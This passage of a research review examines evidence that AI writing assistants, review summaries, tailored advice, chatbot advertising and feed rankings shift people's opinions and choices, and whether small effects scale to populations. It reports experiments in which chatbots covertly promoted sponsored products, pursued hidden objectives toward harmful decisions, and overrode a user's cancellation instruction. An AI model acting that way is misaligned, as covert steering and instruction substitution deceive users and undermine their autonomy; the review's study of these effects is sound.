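The difference may lie in what a warned person has to do. In a conversation, she can give less weight to the arguments of a partner who openly disagrees with her. After writing with an assistant, she has mixed its ideas with her own, and to correct for the bias she would need to know which of her thoughts she would have had without the assistant. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the effects of the same warning in both settings.

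Chance may also partly explain why the warnings failed. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly into four groups, and the assistant shifted opinions by 0.4 standard deviations, a warning that halved the shift would have produced a significant result only about two-thirds of the time. Using the earlier baseline would improve those odds. The failure is therefore good evidence that these warnings did not eliminate the shift, but weaker evidence that they did not reduce it at all. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear alongside each suggestion.

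### Newer systems, other topics and longer delays

These experiments used assistants with a strong, deliberate slant. In the 2023 study, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. A commercial assistant would probably favor one side less consistently. The experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and better models may write more persuasive suggestions.

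*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate kind of co-writing. People filled in a form about their lives, the software wrote the start of a story about them, and they continued it with AI suggestions. In one experiment's story, they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another's, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their daily life. Other participants either read an expert-written text on the same issue or used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effect of co-writing in standard deviations.

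| Topic and outcome | Compared with reading a text on the issue | Compared with unrelated co-writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitude | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitude | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer, but only the satellite story changed policy attitudes much. On science funding, the effect on attitudes was close to zero among people who already knew something about the issue. This fits the idea that suggestions mainly influence people who have not yet formed an opinion, but the difference may also arise because Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes differently in the two experiments. Participants knew they were writing about a policy risk, so the results are evidence of how strongly co-writing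 influences people, but provide little evidence about whether people notice a slant.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the 2023 study, about 14% mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, which is too few to easily explain the result. It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to look consistent. Someone who has just written against fracking may give a matching answer a few minutes later even if her opinion has not changed. A later survey from an apparently unrelated organisation would help to show whether her opinion had changed.

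Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect of writing suggestions lasts for weeks or months, but research on chatbots gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after a conversation, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects still present after about two weeks, but it began with only 53 people. If a half-point shift faded by the same proportion as the one in the larger study, about 0.07 points would remain after ten months. Using the same assistant every day might renew the effect each time, or the person might stop paying attention to the assistant.

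The evidence also needs independent confirmation. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Jakesch's team repeated their experiment on another topic and again found that the assistants swayed people. But Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies. In behavioural priming, the only close replications that succeeded came from teams that included an original author. There is more reason for confidence here than in priming, because the samples were large, the 2026 experiments were preregistered and the proposed causes are ordinary. Even so, a successful replication by an unconnected team would add more than another study from the same group.

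### Bias that nobody planned

Most companies have no reason to make an email program argue against fracking, so it matters whether ordinary assistants also change what people say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a standard model however they liked. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on the question. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

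A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three newer models to revise them in response to an expert's feedback. The students had revised the same essays at the time. Their revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' were larger and pushed the essays in a common direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models often changed the meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, but after a grammar edit the sentence said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

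A writer who overlooks such a change will send out an opinion she does not hold. Abdulhai and colleagues analysed the text but did not measure later opinions on the topic, so their study cannot show whether she later adopts that opinion. Much research on style has the same limitation. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found that suggestions made people's writing more Western. But a person can write in a more American way without coming to hold American values, and finding out whether one leads to the other would require studying the writers themselves over a much longer period.

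## Do AI summaries, recommendations and feeds steer people who discount them?

People encounter AI when they write, through suggestions, and when they read, through the summary at the top of a page, the advice in a chat or the order of posts in a feed. Many say they give what they read from AI little weight. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The experiment tested how far that was true.

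### Summaries that come first

The 278 participants, all American adults, imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, they first read the seller's description from Amazon. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product from 1 to 5 and said how likely they were to buy it.

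Wang and colleagues rewrote Amazon's real summaries, giving each a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. The camera's autofocus, for instance, was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so they could agree with or contradict the summary.

On average, a summary moved ratings 0.64 points toward its verdict. The table breaks this down by position for a product with an average earlier rating, using Wang and colleagues' published coefficients.

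| Type of summary | Shift if read before the reviews | Shift if read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary shown first had a very large effect for a five-point scale. Positive summaries may have had less effect partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion, which left their ratings less room to rise. Reviews moved ratings about equally whether they came before or after the summary, and when the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. Reviews can thus correct a misleading summary, but only for shoppers who go on to read them, and Amazon puts its summary above the reviews.

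Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that summaries had more influence than reviews about twice as often as participants ranked them higher, and call this "unrecognized reliance".

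That conclusion is less certain than the effect of position, because the comparison was exploratory, whereas Wang and colleagues had preregistered the test of position. The figure of "twice" is also rough. Wang and colleagues report that in about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more influential although the summary had moved them more. If the summary had the larger influence in only 27% to 28% of all cases, people almost never recognized it when it did, which doesn't fit the other figures. The percentages probably treat ties differently, since many people did not change their ratings at all.

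More importantly, nobody asked participants which source had influenced them. A shopper might lower her rating sharply after reading that a camera often fails, yet accurately rank the detailed reviews as more helpful. Participants' rankings also correlated somewhat with what had influenced them, at a little over 0.2 in the expected direction.

People in this experiment read the summaries, and a paragraph that criticises every feature of a camera is obviously slanted. At most, they underestimated its influence on them. Real summaries are usually more mixed, so their slant would be harder to notice but would probably also influence people less.

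### Advice that fits the person

An assistant can also adjust its argument to the person reading it. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), ChatGPT introduced a feature in June 2026 that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for later advice. The paper tests whether tailoring the argument changes decisions when the recommendation stays the same.

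Researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, and the researchers had chosen them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. GPT-5.4 argued for one of the six possible orders, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of what the participant thought.

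For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their work, age, income, household and values. It might tell someone who valued security that she would rather own something that lasts. For a separately chosen half, it matched its manner to their personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies and the same sequence of arguments.

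Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35% to 59%. The average movement toward the AI's ranking also rose, from 0.98 to 1.48 on a scale where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2. That is equivalent to one extra swap for every four people. Matching people's personality had no reliable effect.

Tailored arguments did not reliably change how participants rated the AI on any of seven measures, including trust, likeability and whether its ranking was right. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores would have missed the change in people's decisions. But participants' average rating of how much the AI had affected their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale, and they clearly noticed that the AI was using information about them.

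Rahman and colleagues found that people can notice an influence and still be moved by it. The screen showed the AI's ranking next to the participant's own, and the AI defended its ranking openly. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked the AI's ranking, or that the companies were real, but they could see the advice itself. This is therefore not an example of unnoticed influence, although the unchanged ratings make it sound like one.

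The researchers also found that people who started furthest from the AI's ranking judged its advice less correct but moved further toward it. Much of that difference arose because people who already agreed with the AI had no room to move. When movement was measured as a share of the room available, starting distance made no clear difference, but people who doubted the advice were still influenced by it.

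It is less clear that tailoring changed how much people wanted the shares. They also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings shifted toward the AI's ranking by about 27 points whether or not the arguments were tailored. Since the three companies were hard to rank, tailoring may mainly have affected choices that were already close.

An assistant can also change what a person does without changing what she wants. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants whose picture of a user, built up over earlier conversations, overrode a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter that suspended an arrangement, although the instruction had been to cancel it, and 75% of this group sent the letter. Eleven of the senders said that they still intended to cancel. They had either missed the substitution or let it pass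 without changing their preference.

### Errors that remain when the AI has gone

If people only copy an AI, its influence should stop when they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and judged whether each was diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. Some saw an AI's recommendation above each picture. The recommendations were always wrong for one type of sample, which had a 40/60 mix of colours, and right for the rest.

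In an experiment with 199 people, those using an AI misclassified 35% of the samples with a 40/60 split of dark and light cells, compared with 6% for those working alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. People who had used the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned toward the AI's error on evenly split samples, which had no right answer and which the AI had never classified.

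A further experiment with 197 people found an even more persistent effect. Those who used the AI first made errors on 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% afterwards without it. Practising alone first did not protect the others, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they started using the AI.

Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first of these two experiments, 58% of those who had used it said they had detected errors, and in the second, 81% of all participants did. The pictures and recommendations were in plain view, but some people missed the pattern of errors, and perhaps its effect on their later answers, which the researchers did not ask about. Some may also have decided that the AI was a better guide to the disease than the instructions were. Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", but the unassisted trials took place in the same session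 as the assisted ones.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) examined where such a bias might come from and how it might grow. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

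The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When it couldn't learn much from the faces, it could improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. As a check, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then answered "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people then did the task with the program. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the program's, and could then change theirs. Among these first answers, the share that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before the program was introduced to an average of 56.3% while people were using it, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

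Part of the difference came from what people were told about the program. When the researchers said it was another person, people's answers still drifted, but only to 55.3% by the end. Trusting a computer more on a task like this is reasonable, and Glickman and Sharot note that people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

A second experiment tested whether people recognised the influence. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, with help from several algorithms, one of which overstated the answer by about 25 points. On average, participants' own estimates rose by only two points from their earlier ones. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal effects. They therefore underestimated the biased algorithm's influence relative to the accurate one's, but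 may still have believed it had some.

The third experiment is closest to everyday exposure. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants viewed these pictures three at a time for 1.5 seconds. Before and after, they picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32% of the time before and 38% after. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not show this shift. Participants knew the pictures were AI-generated, but the experiment did not establish whether they noticed the imbalance or its effect.

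*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to text. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked character traits for them. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias. Full descriptions written by GPT-3.5 had the same effects. But people could see the AI's advice while they chose, so these experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long their effects last.

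In all these tasks, people judged what something is or what is likely, and none of the tasks measured what people want. Someone who has learned to see more sadness in a crowd has not come to prefer sad faces, and someone who expects a financial manager to be a White man may wish it were otherwise. A changed judgement can change a choice, for example if a recruiter starts to find some applicants more plausible, but nobody measured that here. The experiments show that people can pick up an error from an AI they have watched at work and repeat it when they answer alone.

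### Advertising in chatbot answers

Choices between products are closer to preferences, and companies have an obvious reason to influence them. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

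ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its answers. They help pay for the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and OpenAI lists the Plus, Pro, business and education plans as ad-free. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a new visual format that people see while ChatGPT is generating a picture. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* explains that OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, and also to past chats if the user has personalised advertising switched on. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that a language model infers what the user is looking for over several messages before an auction takes place.

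OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence the answers. If so, the ads are more like banners than advice, though they appear just when someone is choosing what to buy. Users can see that the ads are labeled, but they can't tell from a single answer whether a commercial interest has shaped it.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what would happen if a company dropped that separation. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers' software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

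| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

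Random choice would have produced 20%. Persuasion roughly tripled the share, while position alone had very little effect. The results were similar for all five models.

The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books, tied them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about each one than about the other books. They also disparaged the alternatives with caveats or described them flatly. Conversations with more of this disparagement were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Extra praise had no clear link to that choice, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. A flat description of a rival book gives the reader nothing to object to, as with a one-sided set of writing suggestions.

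Readers saw every recommendation, but most did not notice the bias. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, as did 15% of those who used the subtle one. Everyone who reported no bias scored zero in the last column of the table, so the low scores there mainly reflect people who suspected nothing. When users of the openly persuasive chatbot did suspect bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

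The labels and the warning did not significantly reduce sponsored choices, but the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so they could have reduced them by as much as 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, in a second study. Their explanation is that people learn something about the book from "Sponsored", but not that the chatbot's arguments are slanted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) does report that disclosing an intent to persuade reduces persuasion, based on an experiment in which some people read a notice about the chatbot's intent before the conversation. But the explanation isn't fully satisfying, because Salvi's participants had also heard in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books.

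To test whether readers had come to want the sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. It shows that persuaded readers valued their books about as much as other readers valued theirs, but for most people that was less than a dollar. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. A choice between unfamiliar novels is easy to redirect, and someone who already knows which book she wants should be harder to persuade.

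In an example from *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopper asks for a leather bag and the chatbot suggests a fabric one that is better for the environment and slightly more expensive. A human sales assistant can also respond to a request this way, but an ordinary advertisement can't, so a chatbot is more like a sales assistant than a banner ad.

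Whether a model favors sponsored products depends on its instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests of 23 models by Wu and colleagues, in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild prompting from the company running the service. Across ten open models, the most effective short instruction from a user made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average. These tests involved no human shoppers, and a shopper who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to give that instruction.

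### Feeds

A feed's ranking is harder to discount than a summary because the posts come mostly from other people and nothing on the screen shows which posts the ranking has kept out of view. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the ranking for real users.

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) covered more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them got a feed that showed the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

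*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, some of whom were shown about a third less content from like-minded sources. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, and the results rule out effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's emergency measures around the election reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary ranking. Participants who kept that ranking therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the experiment, which complicates the comparison with the normal feed.

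Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one of them without the company's help and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 1,256 participants installed software that reordered their feeds in the browser for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the software showed people either fewer or more of them. Seeing fewer made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

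In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

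These results conflict less than they seem to. If individual answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 20, a two-point change is a d of 0.1, which the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could have missed. The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to matter, whereas a newest-first feed replaces all the algorithm's choices, good and bad, with recent posts, so its effects may cancel out.

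It probably also matters whether a study turns the algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. If most of a feed algorithm's effect comes in the first weeks, turning it off years later will show little, even if it once changed people's views. The Facebook and Instagram studies turned off an algorithm that people had long been using. They are good evidence that three months without it changes little, but much weaker evidence about its earlier effects.

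Participants in all these experiments could see the posts. On X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to a feed setting and paid them to keep it, so participants knew which one they were using. Piccardi's participants installed the software themselves. The main results of all these experiments concern attitudes and do not show whether people recognised a slant in the ranking or its effect on them. Such awareness can be partial, as with the accounts that people followed. A user who follows an activist knows that she follows him and could explain why, but she may not know that she came across him because of the ranking.

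## How far do the replication failures shrink the worry about AI?

People who worry about AI in everyday software often reason roughly like this:

1. Exposures that people don't notice change what they like, believe or want.
2. AI gives people far more of these exposures and tailors them to each person.
3. The effects add up over months and years, and eventually reach people's values.
4. AI could therefore change the values of a whole population without anyone noticing.

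*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a version of this argument, warning that personalised systems might "gradually shift user preferences toward commercially or politically valuable directions". It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would still seem to be giving people what they want. The paper presents this as a risk, not as an observed effect.

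Large replications have seriously weakened the claim that unnoticed exposures change people, at least for hidden words and unnoticed pairings. How much this reduces the worry about AI depends on how the AI is thought to influence people.

### Which kinds of AI influence need the contested effects?

| How AI might influence people | Does it need a contested effect? | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
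| Words or logos hidden in generated pictures and video | Yes | Brief effects on recognising words, but no dependable effect on choices |
| A brand or button at the edge of the screen | Yes | Mixed results from small experiments, including some dislike |
| Pleasant pictures beside a product | Only if people miss the pairing | An effect close to zero in people who mentioned no pairing |
| The same claim in many summaries | No, but people have to read it | Repeated claims seem somewhat truer |
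| Slanted writing suggestions | No | Opinions shift by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations soon afterwards |
| A chatbot that recommends products | No | Large changes in choices between unfamiliar products |
| Control over which posts or options people see | No | Small shifts in some experiments and none in others |

The replication failures greatly weaken the case that hidden words and unnoticed pairings can change preferences, but they have almost no bearing on slanted suggestions or recommendations. A company that wanted to change opinions could write a sentence that people will read, so it would have little reason to flash a word for ten milliseconds.

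In these cases, people miss the slant, the options left out or the purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective she doesn't know about. It describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. Another study it cites found that chatbots with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during ordinary requests for advice, though the changes were short-term. Users could read every word, so neither result depends on subliminal influence.

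Leaving options out can influence what people choose without changing their preferences. An assistant that books hotels might search only one booking site. A traveller who wanted a cheap, quiet room would still want one, but she would never see what the other sites offered. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) distinguishes this kind of channelling from preference shaping, which would happen over many sessions. One of its examples is a coding assistant that keeps recommending the same tool. A programmer might well come to prefer that tool, but partly for the sensible reason that she has learned to use it.

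### What would a tiny effect do to a large population?

Even a small effect may matter on a platform with a billion users. Suppose opinions on a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve centred on indifference, so that half of the population leans each way. The curve is about 0.4 high at its centre, so a small shift of d standard deviations moves about 0.4d of the population across the middle. A d of 0.02 would move 0.8% of people from one side to the other, or 80,000 people in a population of ten million. A d of 0.07, which Van Dessel and colleagues found for liking a repeated word, would move 2.8%, or 280,000 people.

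The formula works fairly well for a real case. Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant, which favoured social media, had an effect of 0.22. An effect of that size should move about 9% of people, and the share who said social media was good for society rose by ten percentage points.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both of the large studies of writing assistants, told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". About seven million people vote there in a presidential election, so 20,000 is about 0.3% of them. By the same formula, a d of about 0.007 would be enough in a very close race.

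The 0.02 comes from a Facebook experiment in which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) hid some of friends' positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, a fall of 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and slightly more negative ones. The researchers reported a d of 0.001 for the increase in negative words and argued that even this was important, since it would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. The 0.001 is probably a misprint, because their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.01.

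The experiment measured the words people used, which may not have matched their feelings, and it did not measure preferences. The journal's editor later published a note of concern (Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*) about whether people had properly consented, not about the result.

Multiplying a tiny effect by a huge population always gives a large number, and psychologists disagree about what that number proves. *Meaningful Associations Redux* says a small effect can be important when it reaches a large population, concerns something as grave as death, or builds up over time. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) reply that anyone who says a small effect matters at scale needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could be shown to be wrong.

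Both sides discuss aspirin, whose correlation with avoiding heart attacks is only about 0.03. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, point out that this corresponds to a fall in risk from 1.71% to 0.93%, or almost half. But the aspirin researchers counted heart attacks directly, and research on lawn signs comes close to that standard because it counted votes. The calculation for a repeated word extrapolates from ratings of "FEVKANI" to an election, and nobody has tested the steps in between.

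Assuming a single bell curve can also exaggerate how many people a small shift would move from one side to the other. On a divisive question, most people may belong to one of two camps on opposite sides of indifference. Suppose each camp has its own bell curve, and its average member is two of the camp's standard deviations from indifference. Few people are then close to indifferent, so a shift of d moves only about 0.12d of the population across that point. A d of 0.07 would move 0.8% of people instead of 2.8%.

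Tiny effects change the votes only of people whose preferences were already weak. A voter who moves from barely against a candidate to barely in favour has hardly changed her outlook, but her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Tiny effects could therefore decide a close election without changing a population's values.

### Do small effects build up?

Many people use the same software every day, so a single exposure may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose people have one exposure a week, each exposure shifts their opinions by 0.02, and part of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. The table shows the total after 52 exposures.

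| Share of the shift lost each week | Total shift after a year (d) | People moved across the middle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 35% |
| 4% | 0.44 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 2% |

The same weekly exposure could have a very large effect or almost none, depending on how fast the effect fades. If the effect of chatbot conversations on attitudes faded steadily over ten months, it did so at close to the rate in the 4% row. At that rate, fading alone would not prevent a large build-up.

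But the table also assumes that the 52nd exposure works as well as the first. That is false for simple repetition, because later exposures add little and can eventually make people like something less. Arguments may stay effective for longer because an assistant can keep offering new ones, though it will eventually run out of good ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by exposing people to slanted suggestions for a year.

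Researchers who expect small effects to build up often cite a 1985 calculation about baseball by the psychologist Robert Abelson. A batter's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat. Over 1,000 turns, much of the luck cancels out, and skill explains about 75% of the variation in batters' averages. Berggren and Flake show that skill's share grows far less if other stable causes also affect the results. If those causes account for 5% of the remaining variation in a single turn, skill explains only about 6% after 1,000 turns. Opinions have many stable causes, such as family, party, income and experience, so exposure to software is unlikely to grow in importance the way batting skill does in Abelson's calculation.

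This is a good answer to anyone who expects small exposures to explain why one person supports the death penalty and another opposes it, but a weaker one to the worry about AI, because an influence can shift everyone's opinions without explaining the differences between them. If every assistant pushed every user equally toward opposing the death penalty, exposure would explain none of the variation in opinion, even if support collapsed. Berggren and Flake mention only in passing that people get used to things, react against them and tend to return to where they were, but these processes are more relevant here.

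The total effect is also smaller when assistants influence people in opposite directions. If 60% of people use an assistant that shifts their opinions by 0.1 one way, and 40% use one that shifts them by 0.1 the other way, the average opinion moves by only 0.02. This protects election results more than individuals, who have all moved by 0.1 and may now be further apart. The shifts also don't cancel if nearly everyone uses the same model, which is the situation that most concerns Naaman.

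### From liking to values

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A woman using a recipe app might want crisps, plan to spend less on food, think of herself as a careful parent and value her family's security. An advertisement could make her want a different brand of crisps without changing the other three layers.

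Most experiments on exposure test the top layer of preferences, usually with things participants had never seen before. There is less evidence that exposure changes deeper commitments. X's algorithm changed people's positions on some political issues but did not significantly change their party identification. Co-writing a story about science funding hardly changed the attitudes of people who already knew something about the subject.

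Kanwal and Tran nevertheless argue that AI systems help to form preferences at every layer. They cite an experiment from before the 2018 US elections in which giving up Facebook reduced people's political polarisation and increased their well-being. This is good evidence that using a platform can affect more than a choice between brands. But participants gave up everything on Facebook, including their friends' news and the arguments in the comments, so the result doesn't show that unnoticed exposures were responsible.

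A small influence could change someone's values by changing what they do. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when they had no strong preference to begin with. Suppose a ranking puts an animal shelter at the top of a list of charities, and a man who doesn't mind which one he helps volunteers there. After a year he may care deeply about animals. The ranking would have led him to the shelter, but his new values would have come mostly from the year he spent there, and he could explain them perfectly well.

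The influence could also fade at each further step. If a fifth of a change in liking carried over into an opinion, and a fifth of that into a value, a d of 0.07 would shrink to about 0.003. These fractions are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why a result about liking can't simply be extended to values.

These reassurances are weakest for young people. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values. Nearly all of the experiments on AI influence used adults, so they can't show what happens to someone who grows up with these systems.

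### Could AI find effects that psychologists missed?

Psychologists may have failed to find some effects because they could not run large enough experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. That is 392 people for a d of 0.2, about 3,200 for 0.07 and about 39,000 for 0.02. Very few laboratories could recruit the 78,000 people needed in total to detect a d of 0.02 for one picture, but a large platform could do so in an afternoon.

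More data can reveal a small effect but can't make it larger. The large replications put the effects close to zero, with margins of error of about 0.03 for behavioural priming and 0.1 for unnoticed pairings. A platform might find real effects within those margins, but they would probably be small if its methods resembled the ones psychologists tested.

Trying many versions also makes the best one look more effective than it is. Suppose a company tests 100 slogans, each on 1,000 people, and none of them has any effect. Some will still score higher than others by luck, and the best will typically appear to have an effect of about d = 0.08. That effect should disappear if the company retests the slogan on new people. Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) examines it.

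Optimisation can still work despite the winner's curse. Suppose the slogans' true effects differ slightly, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows the average result when the company picks the best of 100.

| People who see each slogan | Apparent effect of the winner (d) | True effect of the winner (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 39,000 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

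If a company tests 100 slogans on 1,000 people each, the winner looks about ten times as effective as it is. With 39,000 people per slogan, or 3.9 million in all, the company finds a slogan with a real but tiny effect. Berman and colleagues likewise separate the error in a winner's score from the loss in effectiveness caused by choosing the wrong version. Picking the highest scorer works well for keeping that loss small, even though its score is inflated. A company's claims about its persuasive powers may therefore be exaggerated even if its software is getting better at persuading people.

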